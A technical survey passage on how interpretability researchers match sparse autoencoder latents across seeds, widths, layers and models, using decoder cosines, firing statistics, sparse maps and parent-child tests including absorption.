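In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind. They trained SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 astrophysics and computer science abstracts, where each embedding is a single vector that summarizes one abstract. Their main dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract. For each latent in a wider dictionary, they found the nearest neighbor in a narrower one.

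Some latents recurred with nearly the same direction, fired on the same abstracts and received similar labels. The researchers called the others novel, which is a broader use of the word than in SAE stitching. Many of these are children, because they cover part of their nearest neighbor's subject and fire on only some of the abstracts it fires on. Others have little in common with their nearest neighbor in meaning or activations, like the fourth latent in the example above. Raising either the width or the number of active latents made nearest neighbors less similar, so a comparison that changes both cannot show that width caused the difference.

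O'Neill and colleagues also compared the astrophysics dictionaries with the computer science ones. Both had latents for generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, but the cosine between them was only 0.61. Ten other pairs had cosines above 0.95 but labels with little overlap in meaning. One pair's labels were "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". The mismatch may come from the labels, because activations in these ten pairs were also similar, at 0.91 on average. A labeling model given only astrophysics abstracts would naturally describe a general notion of substructure in terms of galaxies.

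Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, searched in the opposite direction, from narrow to wide. This shows which narrow latents reappear in the wide dictionary, but not which latents the wide dictionary adds. They trained SAEs of three widths at each layer of a six-layer model that generates molecules as text strings. For each narrow latent, they recorded the highest cosine with any wide latent, and counted the narrow latent as recovered if this cosine exceeded 0.9. The table gives the mean of these cosines, with the share of narrow latents recovered in brackets.

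| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 to 8,192 | 4,096 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 (46.3%) | 0.625 (46.6%) | 0.406 (22.7%) |
| 1 | 0.938 (79.3%) | 0.923 (71.8%) | 0.940 (82.0%) |
| 2 | 0.915 (68.0%) | 0.880 (49.2%) | 0.927 (74.2%) |
| 3 | 0.895 (58.0%) | 0.857 (38.4%) | 0.910 (65.2%) |
| 4 | 0.861 (45.1%) | 0.818 (27.3%) | 0.898 (60.7%) |
| 5 | 0.792 (35.1%) | 0.773 (26.7%) | 0.862 (52.8%) |

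Random vectors gave values between 0.15 and 0.17. From layer 1 on, recovery falls with depth, and faster when the gap in width is larger. The mean cosine falls much less. At layer 3, between the narrowest and widest dictionaries, only 38.4% of latents pass 0.9, but the mean is 0.857, so the latents that fail must average between 0.77 and 0.83. That is about the cosine between P and its children in the example, and Varadi and colleagues likewise suggest feature splitting as one explanation.

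At layer 0, by contrast, the same calculation between the two wider dictionaries puts the average cosine for unrecovered latents between 0.23 and 0.26, not far above chance. Those latents have mostly disappeared rather than split. Neither a mean cosine nor a recovery rate alone would distinguish disappearance from splitting, so both are worth reporting, preferably with the whole distribution. The study also lacks a comparison between two dictionaries of the same width, which would show how many latents are lost through retraining alone.

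### Retraining as a baseline

Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds in Pythia 160M, a small open language model, than in Llama 3 8B. In Pythia, two SAEs trained on the same MLP from different seeds shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. The test is strict. Encoder vectors and decoder directions are matched one-to-one separately, and a latent counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are above 0.7. The latents form two groups by cosine similarity, those with a close counterpart and those whose partner is more or less unrelated, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans.

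More training runs slowly reveal counterparts for some orphans. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run. Many orphans have good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label got a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other run, with an alignment of 0.10, fires on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

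Overlap between seeds was lower for dictionaries that had more latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK ones. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries, which were narrower and used ReLU.

The choice between assignment and nearest neighbor makes little difference in these comparisons. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of common latents either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules produced sets of matched latents with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. But both checks used dictionaries of equal width. When the widths differ, the results cannot agree so closely, because assignment has to leave the wider dictionary's extra latents unmatched.

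Other choices do affect match rates, which makes published rates hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores for each pair of runs: the average nearest-neighbor cosine, the share of latents whose nearest neighbor exceeds 0.7, and the share that pass the strict test of Paulo and Belrose. It uses absolute values of cosines, so two opposite directions would count as a perfect match even though a latent can only add its direction, not subtract it. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) averages the cosine over all pairs in a one-to-one assignment and gets 0.525 for ReLU dictionaries on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. That average could mean that half the latents are near-copies and the rest are unrelated, or that every latent is a mediocre match.

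The number of runs also affects what "stable" means. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent stable if its nearest neighbor reaches 0.7 in every other run, and its main experiments use two other runs. A latent that reappears in 80% of runs would pass this test 64% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues use 95 other runs and require a latent to reappear in at least 95% of them, so the same latent would almost certainly fail.

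They call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of runs. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tend to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their labels but only 11.3% of the labels of stable latents. Removing a given number of stable latents harmed reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

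Unstable latents have different directions in each run, but they cover the same region of activation space. The main dimensions of that region in one run also describe the unstable directions of another run well. Each SAE seems to use different axes for the same space, so a latent without a counterpart may carry information that the other dictionary also has but divides up differently.

### When the best counterpart is still a poor one

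The encoder and decoder assignments can give a latent the same counterpart even when the two latents are not very similar. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 5 million, 25 million or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For one TopK variant at 5 million tokens, the two assignments gave the same counterpart for 66.6% of latents, but the mean decoder cosine was 0.454 and only 2.2% of latents passed the strict test. At 50 million tokens, the two assignments gave the same counterpart for 83.5% of latents, and 28.9% passed the strict test.

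The two figures measure different things, since agreement requires only that the same candidate ranks first on both measures. In 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a candidate with a cosine similarity of 0.45 can score well above every other one while accounting for only about 20% of the latent's squared length.

Shared starting weights may also contribute. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. The latents in one of these pairs may have little in common beyond their starting weights, since their mean cosine is below 0.2 and their labels differ. One label describes the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, and the other describes mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

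Dictionaries can reconstruct activations well and still match poorly. In the same experiments, dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, shows a more extreme case with artificial data, where the true directions are known. He trained 200 ReLU SAEs on mixtures of 256 features in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but a typical feature's best cosine with any latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and chance alone would give nearly 0.4 in so few dimensions. No SAE recovered the full set of features, and doubling the training in one setting changed almost nothing. Two dictionaries can therefore both reconstruct their input well without either having found the features behind it. This was a hard test, with about eight features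 active at once in some settings and an old SAE design, so it does not imply that language-model dictionaries do as badly.

### What a high cosine leaves out

Decoder directions describe what a latent adds when it fires, but not when it fires or how strongly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measured how much this matters in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li matched latents between seeds by one-to-one assignment, then removed a latent's contribution and, separately, its match's contribution from the model's activations, recording how the model's output changed each time. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original latent's change.

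Across three combinations of model, layer and width, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. The lowest figure came from the dictionaries with by far the most active latents, 552 per token. Li also made scrambled copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but moved the encoder vectors to other latents. All 640 pairs then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none passed.

A formula for the difference between two latents' contributions at the site itself makes the gap explicit. Relative to the squared size of the first contribution, the squared error is

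$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

$c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' lists of activations over all tokens, and $r$ is the size of the match's list relative to the original's. Even at the best value of $r$, the error is $1-(c\rho)^2$, which stays below a quarter only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 exceed that error even if they fire on exactly the same tokens in the same proportions. The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for finding related latents, but too low for treating one latent as a replacement for the other.

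Comparing the encoder vectors as well helps a lot and still uses no text. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 mispredicted the outcome for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting.

### Combinations instead of single matches

If two dictionaries use different axes for the same space, a latent in one may correspond to a combination of latents in the other. In the example above, the parent P can be recovered exactly from its children, as 0.625 times A plus 0.625 times B, although its cosine with each is only 0.8. A and B cannot be recovered from P and Q, because neither P nor Q has a component in the second dimension.

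The same researcher tested this idea on language-model SAEs trained with different seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) wrote each decoder direction of one SAE as a weighted sum of a few decoder directions from another, with no negative weights, and called the table of weights a sparse map. For each latent, a greedy search picks the direction that best fits the part not yet explained, readjusts all the weights chosen so far, and repeats until the sum has a cosine of about 0.9 with the original direction or includes 32 directions. A second map does the same for the encoder vectors.

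To score the maps, Li used attribution graphs. Such a graph is a table of how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at the next, at a particular position in the text. He had six pairs of SAEs from different seeds, each with 16,384 latents, at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M. If $A_t$ is one seed's graph at position $t$ and $\hat A_t$ is the version translated from another seed's graph, the score is

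$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert A_t - \hat A_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert A_t\rVert^2}$$

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all entries in the table. A perfect translation scores 1, and a table of zeros scores 0. Averaged over the 30 ordered pairs of seeds, sparse maps scored 0.57 and one-to-one assignment scored 0.22. These are shares of the graph's total squared strength, which strong connections dominate, so 0.57 does not mean that 57% of latents carried over.

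Most of the gain comes from combining many latents. With a limit of one direction per latent and sharing allowed, the score was 0.25. Four directions gave 0.40, and 32 gave 0.57. Some of this comes from the flexibility of the maps, which still scored 0.13 when Li rotated the target dictionary at random, destroying every real correspondence. A single direction was enough for only 20% of the decoder directions at layer 3. Another 15% needed two to four, 36% needed five or more, and 29% never reached the required fit. A list of five or more weighted latents may be a faithful translation, but it is not much help to someone who wants to give one latent the name of another.

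A narrow latent that is a sum of several wide ones does not prove feature splitting, because the change in width need not be the cause. Li also rebuilt the directions of a dictionary with 2,048 latents from those of wider dictionaries. Of the directions he could fit, 85.5% needed at least two wide latents. The figure was 87.8% between dictionaries of equal width trained from different seeds.

The sparse maps also combine directions regardless of whether their latents are active. Li repeated the comparison using only the part of each original graph that involves latents active at that position. Sparse maps scored 0.85 when they could use every latent of the other SAE, but only 0.47 when restricted to its active latents, compared with 0.36 for one-to-one assignment. Most of the drop came from latents that narrowly missed being among the 32 active ones.

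The image-model experiments support the same conclusion. Li replaced a latent with a weighted combination of the contributions that the other SAE's latents actually made, so latents that did not fire added nothing. In the setting with the highest pass rate, this raised the number of passing cases only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. Another dictionary may well contain the directions needed to rebuild a latent, but they are of little use as a replacement if their latents fire on different inputs.

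## Matching latents by when they fire

A researcher can compare two dictionaries by running the same text through both, recording every latent's activation on every token, and looking for latents that fire on the same tokens. This works across layers and even across models because the latents don't need to share an activation space. *Towards Universality* (2024) matches latents between Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, by correlating their activations over a million tokens. Both models use 768 numbers per token, but each learned its own coordinates, so a cosine between their latents' directions would be meaningless. The drawback is that the method requires a lot of text, which *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) mentions before using decoder directions instead.

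### Four measures and an invented count

Pearson correlation takes the strength of the activations into account. If $f_i(t)$ is the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$, and $\bar f_i$ is its average, the correlation between latents $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)\big(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_j(t)-\bar f_j\big)^2}}$$

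It is 1 when the two activations rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The other three measures need only counts. Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which both fire. Then

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

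For two latents $i$ and $j$, Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The necessity of $i$ for $j$ is the share of $j$'s firings on which $i$ also fires. The sufficiency of $i$ for $j$ is the share of $i$'s firings on which $j$ also fires.

Pearson correlation and Jaccard similarity are symmetric, so they stay the same when the two latents are swapped. The swap exchanges necessity and sufficiency, and a large gap between those two shows which latent is broader. The table gives three examples with invented counts on 10,000 tokens. Its last column, the correlation of firings, is Pearson correlation with every activation replaced by 1 or 0.

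| First latent | Second latent | Both fire | Necessity of first for second | Sufficiency of first for second | Jaccard | Correlation of firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, 700 firings | Monday, 100 firings | 98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| X, 300 firings | Y, 300 firings | 114 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Z, 9,000 firings | Monday, 100 firings | 90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

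In the first row, the weekday latent fires in 98% of the Monday latent's cases, and the Monday latent fires in 14% of the weekday latent's cases. This is the pattern we would expect from a parent and child, yet both symmetric scores are low. Even if all 100 of the Monday latent's firings coincided with firings of the weekday latent, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.14 and the correlation only 0.37.

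Suvorikova and colleagues prove the general rule for correlation computed without subtracting the means. When a parent splits cleanly and each child copies the parent's activation on its own cases, the similarity between parent and child is the square root of the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. With seven equal children, each child's similarity to the parent is 0.38. A child would need about 90% of the total to reach 0.95, so matching with a high symmetric threshold finds near-copies but misses every child in a split like this one.

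A correlation threshold low enough to match the weekday pair would also match X and Y in the second row, which have the same correlation although neither contains the other. Necessity separates these two cases, but it can also be high by chance. In the third row, Z fires on 90% of all tokens, so by chance alone it fires on 90% of the Monday latent's tokens. Dividing necessity by the broader latent's overall firing rate corrects for this, giving 14 for the weekday latent (0.98 divided by 0.07) and 1 for Z.

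### Latents across the layers of GPT-2 Small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, applied all four measures in the first large study of this kind. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, through dictionaries of 24,576 latents at each of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. They compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, more than 6 billion pairs in all. To avoid storing about 3 trillion activations, they processed 4,096 tokens at a time and kept only running counts and sums.

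For the three count-based measures, a latent counted as firing only when its activation reached 20% of its own maximum. Maximum activations vary so widely that under a fixed cutoff, some latents would never have counted as firing and others almost always would have. But the rule ignores weak activations, so a general latent that responds weakly to a child's cases could appear not to fire on them. It also makes each latent's count depend on its strongest activation in the sample.

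An experimenter set the correlation threshold for counting two latents as the same by reading the labels of random pairs near a given correlation, judging whether the labels meant the same thing, and raising or lowering the threshold accordingly. The resulting threshold was about 0.95, which is rough because GPT-3.5 wrote the labels and many were inaccurate.

At that threshold, a latent counts as passing through if it has a match in the next layer, disappearing if it has none, and appearing if it has no match in the previous layer. Turnover exceeded 50% of latents at every layer and reached 80% in the later layers. One latent for the word "panic" passed through several layers but had a different label at each.

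The 0.95 threshold makes these turnover figures hard to interpret, because a latent that has only become narrower or broader counts as gone. For example, a layer-8 latent for long number sequences and a layer-9 latent for phone numbers have a correlation of 0.82. If the labels are right, the second is a narrower version of the first, but their correlation is too low to count as a match.

A latent could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary fails to represent it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the directions of vanished latents in that dictionary's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. They suggest that these latents split or merged. Merging fits better, because they tested only latents with a necessity below 0.4 for every latent in the next layer. A latent that had split cleanly would fire in nearly all the cases where its children fire, so its necessity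 for them would be close to 1.

### Logic gates, communities and ablation

Necessity and sufficiency can also identify groups of three latents that resemble logic gates. Balcells and colleagues looked for latents with exactly two upstream neighbors whose necessity was at least 0.999. A layer-2 latent for Estonia has two such neighbors at layer 1, one for locations in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. It almost never fires unless both neighbors do, which resembles AND. They also searched using sufficiency instead of necessity and found groups that resemble OR. Two layer-0 latents respond to names containing "Life", such as MetLife Stadium, and when either fires, a layer-1 latent for "Life" nearly always fires too.

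The resemblance to a true AND is only partial, because the two Baltic latents could often fire together without the Estonia latent. Checking this requires also measuring how often the Estonia latent fires when both Baltic latents do. Errors also add up. If two upstream latents each have a necessity of 0.99, both are guaranteed to fire on at least 98% of the downstream latent's firings, not 99%.

The researchers then linked latents with high scores into a graph and used standard algorithms to find communities, which are groups with many links among themselves. Many communities are simple chains with one latent per layer. In others, a general latent leads to more specific ones. For example, a layer-2 latent fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a layer-4 latent in the same community fires only on court evidence. In three communities the researchers examined,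 latents from the same layer had decoder cosines of at least 0.75. This independently supports the grouping, because the algorithm had not used directions. But another community joined latents for the names "Allen" and "Adams", so latents in the same community are not necessarily the same.

None of these measures shows that one latent causes another to fire. To test for causation, Balcells and colleagues set an upstream latent's activation to zero, rebuilt the residual stream with the original reconstruction error added back, and measured the change in the downstream latent. For each measure and each pair of layers, they tested ten pairs of latents from each of ten ranges of similarity. The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard. A small effect does not rule out a causal link, because a downstream latent that either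 of two upstream latents can trigger may still fire when only one of them is removed.

### What later work added

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, built whole hierarchies from conditional firing rates. They linked latents within a dictionary, mostly in SAEs trained on image models, and scored each link by how often the parent fires when the child does. They also measured how often at least one child fires when the parent does, which is useful because each child may cover only a small part of the parent's firings. In the weekday example, each single-day latent covers a small share of the parent's firings, but the seven together should cover nearly all of them.

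An ordinary TopK dictionary gave a graph of about 2,100 latents, roughly a third of the total. A type of Matryoshka dictionary produced some groups that made sense, such as chickens with roosters, hens and eggs under them. Other groups in the hierarchies contained latents that just happened to fire together. One SAE design gave no graph for CLIP, because its training discourages similar latents from firing at once. Within one dictionary, a lack of joint firings may therefore reflect the training method. Using two separately trained dictionaries avoids part of this problem, because training doesn't penalize latents in one for firing together with latents in the other.

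Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, combined firing statistics with ablation on a much larger scale. They looked for triples in Pythia 160M, made up of a latent $s$ in the residual stream after layer 7, a latent $u$ in the MLP output of layer 8, and a target latent in the residual stream after layer 8. With $z$ for the target's activation, they scored each triple by

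$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\text{std}(z)}$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens on which the named latents fire. The score is high when the target is more active with $s$ and $u$ together than expected from their separate effects. On 20 million tokens, 262,735 triples passed the filters. The researchers then removed $u$'s contribution and counted an effect as strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. The effect was strong for 38,125 triples, or 14.5%.

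Of these strong triples, 88% had a decoder cosine below 0.7 both between $s$ and the target and between $u$ and the target, so a search by direction would have missed them. When $u$ and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, the effect was strong 70% of the time. In this experiment, a high cosine was a more reliable sign of a causal link than a high firing score, but only a small minority of cases had one. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, a smaller share of strong triples (53.6%) fell below 0.7 on both cosines. A causal link does not establish a match, because one latent can help to trigger another without having the same meaning.

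### Rare latents

Firing counts are least reliable for latents that rarely fire, which hold most of the detail in wide dictionaries. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Small, at least 96% of latent pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on so few cases may be spurious. When they recalculated Pearson correlations with 100 million tokens, the average change per pair was only 0.00019. But most correlations are close to zero with either amount of text, so this average is weak evidence about the few pairs that matter for a rare latent.

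Estimating necessity precisely for a rare latent takes a lot of text. Suppose a rare child fires 20 times and its parent fires every time. The measured necessity is 1, but a true value of 0.86 would give the same result about 5% of the time. Ruling out values below 0.999 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 child firings, with the parent firing every time. If the child fires on one token in 100,000, that requires about 300 million tokens, and probably more, because tokens from the same document are not independent.

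Dropping rare latents would make a comparison look better than it is. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different seeds on three language models, with two SAE widths per model. Latents that supplied about 10% of the total squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between seeds. When two latents fire together too rarely to be matched by counting joint firings, it may help to compare the distributions of activations on which each one fires, since that does not require them to fire on the same tokens.

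BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson therefore gave each latent a fixed threshold before counting joint firings, and set the threshold on 5 million tokens so that the latent's firing rate stayed about the same.

### How the choice of text changes a match

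Cosine similarity depends only on the two dictionaries, while every firing measure also depends on the text. Suppose the invented weekday latent still fires 700 times in a different sample of 10,000 tokens, but half of the weekdays mentioned are now Mondays. The Monday latent fires 350 times, 343 of them together with the weekday latent. Necessity is still 0.98, but sufficiency and Jaccard both rise from 0.14 to 0.49 and the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.68, even though neither latent has changed. Necessity is the most stable measure here because it depends on how often the weekday latent fires when the Monday latent does, not on how common Mondays are. It would still change if the weekday latent missed only some kinds of "Monday" and those became more frequent.

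Suvorikova and colleagues measured this effect on TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They compared five SAEs with 64 latents each, once on stories about animals and once on stories about families. Their matching method, optimal transport, can divide one latent's squared activation among several counterparts. In 91 of 120 tests, the share assigned from one latent to another differed between the two topics. The overall mismatch was 2.6% higher on the family stories. About two-thirds of that increase came from changes in how much each latent fired, and the rest from changes in which latents fired together.

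Like necessity and sufficiency, the two shares can differ widely. On the family stories, 98.75% of the squared activation of a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a single latent in another SAE, but this made up only 54.76% of the other latent's total. The overall effect of topic was less clear in larger models. With ten seeds each, GPT-2 Small, Pythia 160M and TinyStories-33M showed no definite difference in total mismatch, although changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

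The length of text over which a researcher counts shared firings also matters. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) treats two latents as firing together if both fire anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. This method separated latents for code and mathematics from the rest, and the correlation of firings was the measure that best predicted where latents lie in activation space. Blocks are useful for finding latents that share a topic but less useful for matching, because latents such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would often fire in the same block even though they never fire on the same token.

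### When firing and direction disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues construct examples of both kinds of disagreement. Suppose activations vary in strength along a single direction. Two latents could share that decoder direction but never fire together, because one fires when the strength is 2 or less and the other when it is above 2. Now suppose every activation is a multiple of the sum of two perpendicular directions, and each direction has its own latent. These latents always fire together, at equal strength, but their decoder directions have a cosine of 0. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so a low reconstruction error cannot show which kind of evidence to trust.

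*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a less artificial case in trained SAEs, where some latents have the correct decoder direction but an encoder that almost never activates them strongly enough to be among the $k$ active latents. Matching by direction would count such a latent as a success, but counting how often it fires would show that it is barely used.

Since the two kinds of evidence can disagree, the combination is more informative than either alone:

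| Decoder directions | Firing | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Mostly the same tokens | Near-copies |
| Similar | Different tokens | Siblings, or a latent that rarely fires |
| Different | Mostly the same tokens | Parts of one larger pattern, or concepts that occur together in this text |
| Similar or moderately similar | One latent's tokens lie within the other's | Parent and child, unless the broader latent fires almost everywhere |

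Even near-copies need not have the same effect on the model's output. For small changes, and if later layers respond in the same linear way on every input, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between the effects of removing two latents is

$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho_{ij}\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation without the averages subtracted, and $J$ is the matrix that turns a change at this site into a change in the output. Latents that rarely fire together therefore cannot have similar effects over the whole text, whatever their directions. The decoder cosine does not limit how similar the effects can be, because $J$ can change the angle between two directions. If later layers ignore the component that two nearly parallel directions share, the small components that remain can change the output in opposite ways.

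## When one latent counts as the parent of another

Most researchers who look for hierarchies in a dictionary start from the rule that whenever the child fires, the parent fires too. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses the term activation coverage for the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. This is the same quantity as the necessity of the parent $p$ for the child $c$. The pair counts as parent and child if coverage exceeds some threshold, such as 0.9.

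The rule works poorly for latents that fire very often. A latent that fires on every token has a coverage of 1 with every other latent, so the rule makes it the parent of them all. Cao and colleagues found a milder case in a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Latent 3098 fires on about 20% of tokens and has no recognizable meaning. Its decoder direction lies close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. Yet most of the narrower latents they could interpret had a coverage of 1 with it.

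Dividing coverage by the parent's firing rate exposed the invented latent Z, but it helps little here. Latent 3098 fires on about 20% of tokens, so unrelated latents would have a coverage of about 0.2 with it, and a coverage of 1 is five times chance. The narrower latents do fire where latent 3098 fires, but they share no meaning with it. A sensible parent that fired on 20% of tokens could not score above five either.

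A cruder remedy is to distrust all broad parents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives some support for this, using 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. It defines a child's parent as the smallest latent that covers at least 70% of the child's tokens. For a sample of parent-child pairs, a language model wrote a rule for each latent. A pair passed if the parent's rule accepted new tokens of the child and the child's rule rejected the parent's other tokens.

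| Parent fires on | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% of tokens | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

In a typical success, latents for Reuters and CNN had a latent for news media as their parent. But 87% of children had one of the broad parents, so most of the links based on coverage were probably meaningless. The test used isolated tokens, which limits it to spelling and the meanings of single words.

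### Does the parent help to represent the child?

Narrow parents can also have false children. Cao and colleagues describe latent 1343 in another GPT-2 Small dictionary, which fires mainly on expressions of time such as "today" and "morning". It has three children by coverage. Two fire on special cases of time, one of them Monday. The third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". Its coverage is perfect because latent 1343 responds weakly to those words and any activation above zero counts as firing. A higher cutoff would remove this child, but it could also remove real children if their parent responds only weakly to the words they fire on.

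Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to tell the child's tokens from all others. The probe's weights give a direction $d_c^*$ for the child's concept, and the pair's score is

$$S(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ \ d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

A high score requires both decoder directions to point partly toward the child's concept. The two time-related children scored high with latent 1343, but the political one scored much lower. For ten apparent children of latent 3098, thousands of other latents in the dictionary matched the probe better than 3098 did.

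The score cannot reach 1 for every pair. If the parent and child directions are perpendicular, their squared cosines with any third direction add up to at most 1, so the smaller cosine is at most 0.71. Directions within one dictionary are often nearly perpendicular. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine between parent and child was 0.044 in a dictionary trained with the new method and 0.060 in an ordinary TopK one. Some of those pairs are presumably spurious, but low values can also be expected for real pairs, because when both latents fire, the child only has to supply what the parent leaves out. A search by decoder direction may therefore find a child's parent in a narrower dictionary but miss its parent in the child's own dictionary.

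The reconstruction condition is not enough by itself either. The probe for the Monday latent matched latent 4002 slightly better than it matched the time latent. Latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to respond to numerical prefixes, so it shares some tokens with the Monday latent. It fails the coverage condition for a parent because it is not general enough to include the Monday latent's cases.

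The probe is a weak point of the method because it could give a real parent a low score if it is trained against close siblings. A classifier that separates Mondays from Tuesdays needs what is specific to Monday. The weekday component they share helps only to separate Mondays from the many tokens that are not weekdays. Cao and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their larger tests by checking only whether both directions rank among the dictionary's five best matches to the probe.

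### Absorption

A true parent can fail the coverage test completely. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the reason when they tested how well latents detect a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and trained a probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then looked in each Gemma Scope dictionary for the latent whose encoder vector best matched each probe.

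In one dictionary at layer 3, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", which the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead.

To test whether latent 1085 had taken over the missing information, the researchers removed it and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. No other latent had nearly as large an effect on this word. They then repeated the test after deleting the part of latent 1085 that points along the "starts with S" probe, and the effect almost disappeared. Latent 1085's cosine with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount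 of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

The sparsity penalty explains this arrangement, just as it explains why a weekday latent may not remain alongside a "Monday" latent. If the "short" latent's direction also includes the S direction, the general latent can stay off, and the dictionary reconstructs the word equally well with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

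They reproduced it with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the SAE changed two latents:

| Latent | Fires when | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 is present without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
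| 1 | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 plus feature 1 |

Feature 0 is present whenever feature 1 is, so it is a perfect parent. But latent 0 never fires with latent 1, so their coverage is 0. Latent 0 also fails to fire in a fifth of the cases where feature 0 is present. The two latents' decoder directions still have a cosine of 0.71. Latents with similar directions that fire on different tokens may therefore be a parent and child affected by absorption, or siblings like those considered earlier.

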